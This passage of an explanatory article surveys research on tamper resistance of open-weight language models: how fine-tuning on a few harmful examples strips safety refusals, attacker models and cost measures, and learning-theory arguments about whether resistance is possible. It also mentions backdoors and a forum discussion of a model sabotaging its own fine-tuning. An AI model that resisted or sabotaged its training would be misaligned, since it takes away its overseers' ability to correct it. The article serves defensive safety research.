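# Can neural networks be made to resist fine-tuning?

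## What it means for a model to resist fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The language models behind chatbots have billions of them. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs come close to what the trainer wants, and anyone who has the weights can continue training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital can use it to turn a general model into one that writes discharge letters. Someone can also use it to remove a safeguard, which is a property that the makers put into the model to prevent harmful use, such as refusing certain requests or lacking dangerous knowledge. Tamper resistance is how hard it is to undo a safeguard by changing the weights.

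### Training in one small example

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a network with a single weight, θ. The network ignores its input and outputs θ. The loss, which measures how wrong the output is, equals ½(θ − y)², where y is the target. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction in which it falls fastest. Here, each step moves θ a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target, and that fraction is the learning rate.

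Suppose the makers want the output 0. They start the weight at 0.8 and choose a learning rate of 0.5, so each step halves the weight's distance from 0, taking it to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. After ten steps the weight is within a thousandth of 0. This long first stage is pretraining. Someone else then takes the finished network and trains it to output 1. The loss on the new target starts at about 0.5. The same rule takes the weight to roughly 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and after three steps the loss is below 0.01. This second stage is fine-tuning. It differs from pretraining only in its target and starting point.

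The number of steps depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.1 the second stage takes 19 steps instead of three. At 1 it takes a single step. Above 2, every step overshoots and ends farther from the target than it began, so the loss grows. This limit is lower when the loss has higher curvature, meaning that it bends more sharply around the current weights.

In a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining uses far more tokens than fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, while their longest fine-tuning attack used 300 million, less than a thousandth as many.

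### Why the question arose

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. The developer can do none of this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them switched off, so the only remaining protection is whatever is built into the weights.

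The stakes rise as models become more capable, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Chinese developers in particular have embraced open release, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

The finding that made researchers take the problem seriously came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two chat models whose makers had invested heavily in training them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned each on as few as ten harmful examples. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions. For Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share of answers with the worst possible grade rose from 0.3% to 50% after five gradient steps.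 For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid OpenAI service without seeing the weights, it rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. Both models are long obsolete, but the field exists because removing a safeguard takes so much less effort than building one.

The same experiments found that safeguards can also be lost by accident. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, raised the rate of answers graded most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Accidental loss and deliberate removal call for different remedies, because a user who loses a safeguard by accident will usually accept help in keeping it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can also impose that help by adding safe examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the rate for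 GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When others fine-tune open weights, the company can't add anything to their training data. A defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning may be well worth having, but surviving it is weak evidence that the defence would withstand a deliberate attack.

### Who the attacker is

In this literature, an attacker is anyone who fine-tunes a model towards something its makers tried to prevent. The strength of a claim of resistance depends on how much knowledge and what resources the attacker is assumed to have. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) states these assumptions most explicitly. Its attacker has all the published weights and knows how the defence works, but doesn't know any secret choices made in applying it. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography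 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. The principle suits open-weight models especially well, because a defence that depends on nobody looking closely at the weights will not last long once thousands of people have them.

The attacker's training budget, on the other hand, is limited. It is far less than would be needed to pretrain an equivalent model or train a new one to imitate the protected model's outputs, because no defence in the weights can stop someone with the resources to do either. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) based its definitions on a training budget and assumed that the attacker has enough harmful data to train on. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds that a realistic attacker also controls the training settings, including the learning rate. This matters in the one-weight network, where a defence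 that forced 19 steps on an attacker limited to a learning rate of 0.1 would do nothing against one who could choose a rate of 1.

Developers can play the attacker themselves before releasing a model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published by OpenAI in August 2025, describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity in order to estimate the worst case. The resulting model still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This exercise measured how dangerous the model was after an attack rather than how difficult it was to attack, which needs to be measured separately.

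### Recovery time and cost ratio

The simpler measure counts training updates. Fix an attack dataset and a level of loss, ε, low enough to count as success. Let A stand for the attack protocol: which weights it trains, by what update rule, with what learning rate, and how it draws its data. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the smallest number of updates t at which the expected loss on the attack data has fallen to ε:

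τ(θ; A) = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

Here θ is the set of released weights, θₜ is the weights after t updates, and E averages over the randomness in the attack. If the loss never gets that low, τ is infinite. In the one-weight network with ε = 0.01, τ is 19, 3 or 1, depending on which of the three learning rates the attacker uses. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* similarly distinguishes strong resistance, where harmfulness never passes a set threshold however long the training, from weak resistance, where passing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows.

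Updates are an imperfect currency. One update may cost far more than another, and work that the attacker does on the weights before the first update does not appear in the count at all, so Rosati and colleagues note that a claim about computing cost has to state it separately. Sakamoto and colleagues measure cost directly, in GPU-hours (hours of work by one of the processors used for training). Call the original model f and the protected one g, and let C(g → p) be the cost of the cheapest attack that brings g to performance p on some task. The protection has a cost ratio of κ, a number greater than 1, if

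C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

for every task and every target p. "Every" makes this a demanding standard. A defence that multiplies the cost by fifty on one task and by two on another has a κ of no more than two.

The second condition is that the protected model stay useful, meaning that its loss on every task must be within a small tolerance of the original model's. Without this condition, scrambling the weights would count as a solution, because it would make the model hard to fine-tune, though also useless. The attacker must also keep the model useful. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model largely keeps its general abilities, which in their experiments meant losing no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this requirement, some models scored as very harmful even though they had become too incompetent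 to help anyone do harm.

Both measures also need a test for whether the unwanted ability has come back. For refusals, researchers give the model harmful requests and grade its answers. For dangerous knowledge, they usually use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-choice questions, so blind guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to hazardous but not itself hazardous, on subjects such as virology, the history of bioweapons and the genetic modification of viruses. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. A recovered score therefore doesn't show that the model has regained the capacity for harm. Models can also answer multiple-choice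 questions correctly by using shortcuts instead of knowledge of the subject, so O'Brien and colleagues prepared a subset of the questions that guards against this, as well as a fill-in version.

### Why the cheapest attack is the one that counts

Sakamoto and colleagues define cost as a minimum over all attacks, and Rosati and colleagues require a guarantee to hold for the fastest attack in the family it covers. An average would mislead because an attacker needs only one attack that works. In the small example, the average recovery time over the three learning rates is nearly eight steps, but an attacker can choose the fastest rate.

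The attacker does not know beforehand which attack that will be, so Sakamoto and colleagues count the search, including every failed trial, as part of the attacker's cost. That seems right for a lone attacker with a single task. It is less reassuring when people share results, because one of them can do the search, recover an unprotected model and pass it to everyone else. They acknowledge that κ compares single adaptations, while the cost of a recovery that many people reuse is spread over all of them.

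Researchers can only approximate the minimum by trying many attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack against 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing, and kept the most damaging result that left the model useful. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. They also report an average over the malicious attacks, as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would have to do. The choice of attacks can reverse the verdict on a defence. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of harmful fine-tuning, while independent testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

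### Resisting one kind of training, or all of it

Most proposals aim to block harmful fine-tuning without impeding other fine-tuning. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines the goal as making fine-tuning difficult on a harmful task but not on other tasks, while keeping the model good at what it was first trained to do. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats easy harmless fine-tuning as optional, since a model that resists all fine-tuning also resists the harmful kind. But it warns that blocking harmless fine-tuning would give people with innocent purposes a reason to break the defence.

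Selective resistance requires more from the defender, who must define what counts as harmful and supply examples of it. The defence then has to hold against data the defender never saw, possibly on a related subject. Much scientific knowledge also has both good and bad uses, so a clean boundary may not exist. Sakamoto and colleagues avoid these problems by raising the cost of fine-tuning on any subject. An attacker can't get around such a defence by choosing a different dataset, but a hospital fine-tuning the model on its discharge letters faces the same added cost. Users can still run the model on their own machines and inspect it, which for some purposes is most of what they want from open weights.

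### Absolute, provable, or merely large

*Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a short statement of a research programme, describes the aim as making unwanted training "either impossible, hard, or expensive". It also raises the question of how an outside party could certify the result. Discussions of resistance often fail to distinguish between impossible, hard and expensive, though a model can meet one of these standards without meeting another.

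Resistance would be absolute if τ were infinite against every attack. Casper and colleagues think this is impossible. They write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that defenders can only hope to make the work laborious.

Resistance can be proved against a stated family of attacks. Rosati and colleagues use the term "certificate" for a lower limit on recovery time that is calculated from some property of the released model and holds for every attack in the family. For example, if the attacker of the one-weight network must use a learning rate of 0.1, simple arithmetic proves that 18 steps are not enough. This proof is correct but nearly useless, because anyone free to choose the learning rate would use a different one.

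Whether resistance is large enough to matter depends on the original cost of the attack and how much the attacker can spend. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If resistance multiplied the cost by 100, a thirty-dollar attack would cost three thousand dollars, which would deter a casual attacker but hardly trouble an organised group.

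## The argument from learning theory that resistance is impossible

People believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard partly because attacks keep succeeding. There is also a theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on whether past attacks succeeded. It comes from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs before its success on them reliably predicts its success on new cases. For a given architecture, one can calculate an amount of data that is enough to learn any task the architecture can handle, and the calculation doesn't involve the released weights. If so, nothing the makers do to the weights can permanently prevent the model from learning a harmful task.

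### Choosing the best function in a class

The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with a hypothesis class, H, the set of functions from which the learner may choose. For a neural network, H contains every function that the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. For the one-weight network that outputs θ, H contains only one constant function for each value of θ. For a large language model, H includes functions that answer virology questions well and functions that refuse to answer them, but the vast majority produce gibberish.

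A task is a probability distribution D over examples, such as questions paired with correct answers. The true error of a function h, written L_D(h), is its average loss over D. Nobody can measure this directly. The learner has only a sample S of m examples, each drawn independently from D, and the average loss of h on this sample is its empirical error, L_S(h). Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function in H with the lowest empirical error.

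The rule can pick a function with a high true error. For example, H may contain a function that memorises the m training answers and answers "no" to everything else. The rule may pick this function because its empirical error is zero, but if half of all the correct answers are "yes" and questions rarely repeat, its true error is about one half.

It cannot go wrong in this way if every function in H has an empirical error close to its true error, all at the same time. This condition is uniform convergence. Suppose the two errors differ by at most ε/2 for every function. Let ĥ be the function that the rule picks and h* the best function in the class. Then

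L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h*) + ε

The outer two steps hold because the errors are close, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical error. So the chosen function's error is within ε of the lowest available.

### How many examples are enough

For a single function, fixed in advance, the problem is the same as in opinion polling: how far can the average of a random sample stray from the true average? If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the chance that the two differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). With |H| functions in the class, the chance that at least one of them strays that far is at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the learner will accept, and solving for m gives

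m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

With that many examples, empirical risk minimisation has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a function whose expected error is within ε of the lowest in the class. This holds for every task, including harmful ones.

The formula applies only to a finite class of functions, and a network's class is finite because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with n weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16n) possible settings and can compute at most that many functions. Take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, which means the attacker accepts five extra errors per hundred questions and a 1% risk of an unlucky sample. The formula then gives about 4,200 examples for a class with a single function, plus about 8,900 for each weight. That comes to about 8.9 million examples for a network of 1,000 weights and about 70 trillion for a network of 8 billion.

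No attacker will ever collect seventy trillion examples, which is more than a hundred times the number of tokens on which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models. But the formula gives a number that is enough for any task, and a particular attack may need far fewer. Qi and colleagues removed much of a chat model's tendency to refuse with ten examples. The impossibility argument requires only that the number is finite and that the makers cannot raise it.

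### The missing starting point

The makers cannot raise the number of examples the formula gives, because it depends only on the desired accuracy, the accepted risk and the size of the class, not on the weights from which training starts. In the one-weight network, given examples whose target is always 1, empirical risk minimisation returns θ = 1 whether the makers left the weight at 0, at 0.8 or at −1,000. Gradient descent does depend on the starting point. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 19 steps from 0 and 85 from −1,000.

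A defence that changes only the weights moves the model from one function in the class H to another without changing H, so the harmful function is still in the class. For most defences, this can be shown directly. If the developers trained the model to refuse or to unlearn something, the weights it had before that training give it the unwanted ability. If they filtered dangerous documents out of the pretraining data, training the same architecture on the unfiltered data would produce such weights. The attacker can also keep the model useful by mixing harmful questions with ordinary ones in the attack data, since the best function for the mixture handles both.

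A defence that alters the architecture changes H, and with it the number of examples needed, but the guarantee still applies to the new class. To escape it, the makers would need an architecture that can compute useful functions but no harmful ones. This is hard to imagine for a general language model, because so much of science can be used for both good and bad purposes. An attacker who has the weights can also change the architecture.

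The theorem proves that if a fixed architecture can perform the harmful task, a finite number of examples is enough to identify a function that performs it nearly as well as the architecture allows, whatever weights the makers release. It assumes that the attacker can get that many independent examples and that the loss is bounded. The share of wrong answers is bounded, but the usual loss for predicting the next token has no upper limit, so one would have to cap it. A cap of b instead of 1 multiplies the number of examples by b².

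The argument depends most on the assumption that the attacker finds the minimiser. Empirical risk minimisation specifies which function to choose, but not how to find it. An attacker could in principle try every setting of the weights, but even for a network of 1,000 weights, the number of settings has 4,817 digits. Real attackers use gradient descent from the released weights, and recovery time is the number of updates they need. The theorem bounds the number of examples, but not the number of updates. It rules out a network that stays harmless however much data and search the attacker uses, but leaves open whether a network could make the search very long.

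### The version for infinite classes

If we count functions by the bits in the weights, storing the same network at 32 bits per weight instead of 16 doubles the number of examples, though the network has hardly changed. A better measure of a class is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it around 1970. It applies to functions that output yes or no, and it is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function matching each possible pattern of outputs.

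Rules of the form "yes if x is below a", where x and a are points on a line, have VC dimension 1, even though a can take infinitely many values. Any single input can get either answer, depending on a, but for two different inputs, no value of a gives no for the smaller and yes for the larger. The VC dimension usually grows with the number of parameters, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class with one parameter, built from a sine wave, whose VC dimension is infinite because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any pattern of answers.

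If the VC dimension is a finite number d, then the number of examples that suffices is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The starting weights again don't appear in the formula. If d is infinite, no number of examples suffices for every task. But d is always finite for a network with a fixed number of bits per weight, because it can't exceed the total number of bits. The theorem covers yes-or-no classification. Similar results hold for some other kinds of learning, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David caution that the theorem doesn't extend to all of them, because other methods can learn some tasks that empirical risk minimisation can't.

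This version has a matching lower bound. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves that if the number of examples is no more than half the VC dimension, every learning method has some task on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a function that makes no errors. Large networks have enormous VC dimensions and attackers have modest datasets, which raises the question of whether a model's makers could make the harmful task one of the hard ones.

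A defender probably can't make a subject like virology as hard to learn as the task in the proof. The proof finds that task by assigning answers to inputs at random, so that the answers already seen carry no information about the rest, and virology isn't random in this way. The hard task also depends on the learning method, which the attacker can change, while the defender can't change the structure of the subject. Sutherland warns that lower limits of this type describe extreme worst cases and may have little bearing on the problems people actually meet. The same caution applies to the upper limit of 70 trillion examples.

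### Outweighing the evidence

A second route to the same conclusion goes through probability. A Bayesian learner starts by giving every function a prior probability and revises these probabilities as examples come in. Compare a safe function s with a harmful function h. After the learner has seen some data,

P(h | data) / P(s | data) = [P(h) / P(s)] × [P(data | h) / P(data | s)]

The makers can try to shrink the first ratio on the right, but the attacker controls the second by choosing the data. Suppose the makers have pushed the odds against h to 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, about 10³⁰ to 1, and each of the attacker's examples is twice as probable under h as under s. Each example then doubles the odds in favour of h, so the odds are even after 100 examples, and after 110 the harmful function is about a thousand times more probable than the safe one. To make the attacker use a million examples, the makers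 would have to push the odds against h to 2 to the power of a million.

Unlike the theorem, this version accounts for what the makers did before release, through the prior. They can increase the evidence needed to single out the harmful function, but only by making that function exponentially less probable, and the amount needed stays finite unless they make its probability exactly zero. The two versions are closely related. If every function in H starts out equally probable, each has a prior of 1/|H|, and the evidence needed to single one out grows with ln|H|, the term that dominates the finite-class formula.

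A reader's comment under *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a forum post on whether a model could sabotage its own fine-tuning, applies this reasoning to neural networks. The commenter cites a conjecture that stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples) approximates Bayesian learning if its settings are right. The commenter adds that Bayesian learning is universal and reversible, so suitably chosen counter-evidence can reverse any change that evidence has made. The comment is about sabotage by the model, but the same reasoning implies that if developers train a safeguard into a model, further training can remove it. The commenter offered the argument as an intuition, "some way from being a mathematical proof".

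The claim is right for an ideal Bayesian learner under two conditions. First, no function's probability may fall to exactly zero, because the learner could then never bring that function back. This happens if the learner rules out a function after a single wrong answer, but not if it allows for noise in the data. Second, the counter-evidence must be available. The same commenter brought up backdoors, which are responses that a model gives only when its input contains a secret trigger. Training a backdoor away may require examples that include the trigger, which may be impractically hard to find. This is less of an obstacle for an attacker who wants to remove a refusal, because the attacker knows which requests the model refuses.

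Another participant doubted that stochastic gradient descent is reversible. A common form of it resembles a physical system with friction, which loses energy as it settles and might end up in a state it can't leave. The participant gave the example of grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training answers abruptly learns the general rule behind them, and asked what loss function would make it unlearn the rule for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). But an attacker only needs to restore the unwanted behaviour, which doesn't require running training backwards, and the weights that produce it needn't resemble any the network had before.

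### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

The Bayesian argument applies to real networks only to the extent that the conjecture does. The idea is not new. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) starts from the fact that, with a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent moves toward a low point of the loss and then keeps bouncing around it. With the right settings, the points it visits approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a Bayesian learner would hold after seeing the data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would be exact if the random error in the gradient were the same everywhere, equally strong in all directions, and of just the right overall strength. A real network is unlikely to meet all of these conditions.

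Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a small network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, repeating the training a million times from different random starting weights. They then recorded how each trained network classified 100 new images. A network this flexible could fit the training images perfectly while producing any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers on the new images.

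For comparison, Mingard and colleagues estimated how often each pattern would occur if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that classified all the training images correctly. This is literal Bayesian learning. Doing it directly would take too long, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. Only 913 patterns turned up in both samples, but they accounted for 97.7% of the gradient-descent runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws, and the two probabilities for a given pattern were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other architectures and training methods, on pictures of clothes, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also reports that a Bayesian calculation captures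 the dominant behaviour of trained networks, with smaller deviations that depend on the training settings.

These are small networks answering yes-or-no questions, and each comparison covers only 50 to 100 test items. Two other features of the experiment matter more for tamper resistance. Every run began from random weights, whereas fine-tuning a protected model begins from weights that its makers may have chosen to make training go badly. Mingard and colleagues also discarded any run that failed to fit the training images within a set number of iterations, which is the kind of failure a defence is meant to cause. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where successful training from random weights ends up, but little evidence about whether training succeeds from weights chosen to hinder it.

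A later paper, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), calls the strong form of the conjecture, that training samples networks from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false for real-world neural networks". A variant of gradient descent with carefully added noise samples from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same problem, and also departs from the posterior at small scales.

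Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) defend a qualified form of the conjecture in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are easy to enter and others are nearly sealed off. They find that, with reasonable settings, the weights settle locally into a tempered version of the posterior, which gives the data more or less influence than strict Bayesian learning would, with a correction for which regions training can reach. This correction is critical for an attacker. An ideal Bayesian learner can shift its belief to any function with a non-zero prior, however different from the one it currently favours, but gradient descent has to reach that function by moving through weight space, and a defender might be able to block the way. The conjecture therefore makes reversibility plausible for ordinary networks, but gives much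 weaker grounds for expecting it in a network built to resist fine-tuning.

### Starting again from nothing

The last version of the argument does not depend on learning theory. However well the makers protect the weights, an attacker can train another model, either by pretraining from scratch or by distillation. In distillation, the attacker runs the protected model on many inputs and trains a new network to reproduce its outputs. This does not modify the protected weights, so their arrangement cannot prevent it. If the protected model is still useful, its outputs must be good enough to train on.

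This puts a ceiling on resistance. Let C_new be the cost of the cheaper of the two routes to a comparable unprotected model. Once the attacker has that model, adapting it costs about as much as adapting the original model f. So for the protected model g and any target performance p,

C(g → p) ≤ C_new + C(f → p)

Dividing by C(f → p) shows that the cost ratio κ is at most 1 + C_new / C(f → p). Sakamoto and colleagues' limit on the attacker's budget reflects this ceiling, and they treat the costs of pretraining and distillation as being of the same order. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) likewise exclude attackers with the resources to do either.

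The limit on resistance is high. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining run used about 1,800 times as many tokens as their longest attack. For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to tokens. If training from scratch meant repeating that run, a defence could therefore in principle make the attack require up to about 1,800 times as much compute before training from scratch became the better option. The possible ratio is higher still for a shorter attack. The argument proves that resistance has a limit, but it doesn't show that any existing defence comes near it.

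The argument assumes that the attacker has the computing power, skill and data to train a comparable model. Distilling a model that refuses dangerous requests, or lacks dangerous knowledge, produces a new model that is easy to fine-tune but has not learned the dangerous material, so the attacker must still supply it. The theorem also applies only to attackers who can collect enough examples. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data can hold attackers back. If somebody else releases an unprotected model of similar ability, the attacker can simply download it, so C_new, the resources needed to start again, becomes very small.

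## Why the argument may not hold for deep networks

Real attackers have to reach the harmful function by gradient descent, with limited data, from weights that the makers chose. The theorem does not account for these conditions, so a network might resist fine-tuning without contradicting it.

### The difficulty of the search

Finding the function with the lowest error on the training data can be extremely hard even for tiny networks. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* studies a network with n yes-or-no inputs and three nodes. Two hidden nodes each take a weighted sum of the inputs and output +1 if it passes a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. The third node combines their outputs in the same way. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights gives the correct output for every example in a training set. A fast general method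 for deciding this would also give fast methods for many other hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

In their proof, Blum and Rivest turn a puzzle into training data. Several committees draw their members from the same group of people, and the puzzle is to divide the people into two camps so that no committee falls entirely within one camp. Blum and Rivest convert each person into an example with the answer −1 and each committee into an example with the answer +1. They choose the inputs so that the network can fit all the examples only if such a division exists. Anyone who could always train the network could therefore always solve the puzzle.

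Tolerating some mistakes doesn't necessarily help. Judd had already shown that, for a more irregular family of networks, getting just two-thirds of the examples right is also NP-complete. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) place exact training in a class of problems that most experts believe are even harder. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) proved that for some standard training problems a nearly optimal network exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute it with probability greater than one half.

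All of these results concern the worst case. Blum and Rivest's proof relies on examples constructed to encode a puzzle, and data from a field such as virology are not constructed that way. An attacker also doesn't need to find the exact optimum, a limitation that *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* acknowledges. In addition, a task that is hard for one network may be easy for another. Blum and Rivest showed that a single node, which is easy to train, can fit the same examples as a variant of their three-node network if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs.

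These results weaken the claim that an attacker can always find the best function, but they don't show how the makers could hinder the search. The search is hard because of the architecture and the training data, and the makers' choice of weights affects neither.

### The parity game

Gradient descent can also fail on tasks that other methods solve easily. In the standard example, a learner sees random strings of n bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in the same hidden positions is odd or even, and has to learn to label new strings. If the hidden positions are the first and third of four, then 1011 is even because both positions hold ones, and 1001 is odd because only the first does.

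With 30 bits there are about a billion possible secrets. For the same accuracy and risk as before, the formula for finite classes shows that about 21,000 examples are enough to learn any of them. Solving for the secret with algebra takes far fewer, because each labelled string gives a linear equation in arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. A few more than 30 examples usually determine the secret, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

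In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) used gradient descent to train a network on the same task. The network had one wide hidden layer and could represent the right answer for every possible secret. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the strings got longer. At around 30 bits, it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

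This happens because the gradient is an average over inputs, and the secret affects it only through the correlation between the labels and the way the network's output responds to a small change in the weights. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. A fixed pattern of responses cannot correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own squared size. With 2ⁿ possible secrets, the average squared correlation is at most 1/2ⁿ of that squared size. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is so small that nearly every secret produces the same gradient. A larger or deeper network doesn't avoid this.

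*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result from parity to almost any set of nearly pairwise independent functions, for any regular architecture and loss. It makes an exception for carefully tuned input distributions, which can make the gradient informative again. This exception matters here because attackers choose their own training data. In the parity game, a player who could request labels for particular strings could find the secret set by asking about strings with a single 1, since the label of each string is odd exactly when the position of its 1 is in the set.

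Richer labels also help. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several images, each containing a slanted line, and asked for the parity of the lines' directions. Once there were enough images in each example, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress, even over 20,000 steps. Networks that were also given each line's direction during training learned the task in only 2,500 steps.

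The parity result depends on the task being a random secret, and a harmful subject is unlikely to resemble one. Qi and colleagues' attack succeeded with only ten examples, which suggests that the gradient in an ordinary chat model is highly informative about what the attacker wants. To get similar protection, a defender would have to find weights at which the gradient carries almost no information about the harmful task. The parity result doesn't show how to find such weights, because it holds at all weights.

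### Limited data and loose bounds

Real attacks use far fewer examples than the theorem's guarantee requires. With a few thousand examples, a huge number of functions in the class fit the data perfectly. Empirical risk minimisation ranks those that answer new virology questions well no higher than those that have only memorised the training answers.

Gradient descent usually ends at one of the useful functions because it starts from weights that already encode language and much general knowledge. So small attacks succeed because of the starting weights, which the theorem leaves out. The defender chooses those weights, and this is the best reason to think that a defender could make small attacks fail.

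A sharper theorem might cover small datasets, but a decade of work suggests that it would have to depend on more than the hypothesis class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can memorise large sets of pictures with random labels. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so such a network has an empirical error near zero and a true error no better than chance. Uniform convergence requires the two errors to be close for every function in the class, so it fails at these data sizes. Yet the same architecture classifies new pictures well when it is trained on the correct labels.

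Researchers responded with bounds that also depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter tested several of these bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. The bounds rose as the training set grew, even though the networks' actual error fell.

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a case in which this kind of bound has to fail. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 1,000-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1, and it did well on new points. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label, and the network got every moved point wrong. This altered dataset was as likely to arise by chance as the original. A bound that holds for every function on nearly every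 dataset must therefore allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between training error and test error, which makes it useless.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. If the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension, no estimate calculated from the examples, the learned function and the class is always within about 1/8 of the true error. Any such estimate misses by that much for a large share of the combinations of task and learning method in the proof. Bounds can still be tight if they assume something about the task or the training method. Gastpar and colleagues also stress that their results can be read in other ways, and that scholars disagree about which published bounds the results cover.

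These results do not refute the impossibility argument, because a loose upper limit on the number of examples is still an upper limit. But they do show that predicting a realistic attack requires looking at the starting weights and how training changes them, because the hypothesis class alone gives little information about it.

### Two starting points with the same outputs

A network with two weights is enough to show how much the start can matter. Rosati and colleagues consider the function f(x) = abx, where x is either 1 or −1 and the attacker wants f(x) = x. Any a and b whose product is 1 will do. The squared loss is ½(ab − 1)², and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights as follows:

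a ← a + η(1 − ab)b

b ← b + η(1 − ab)a

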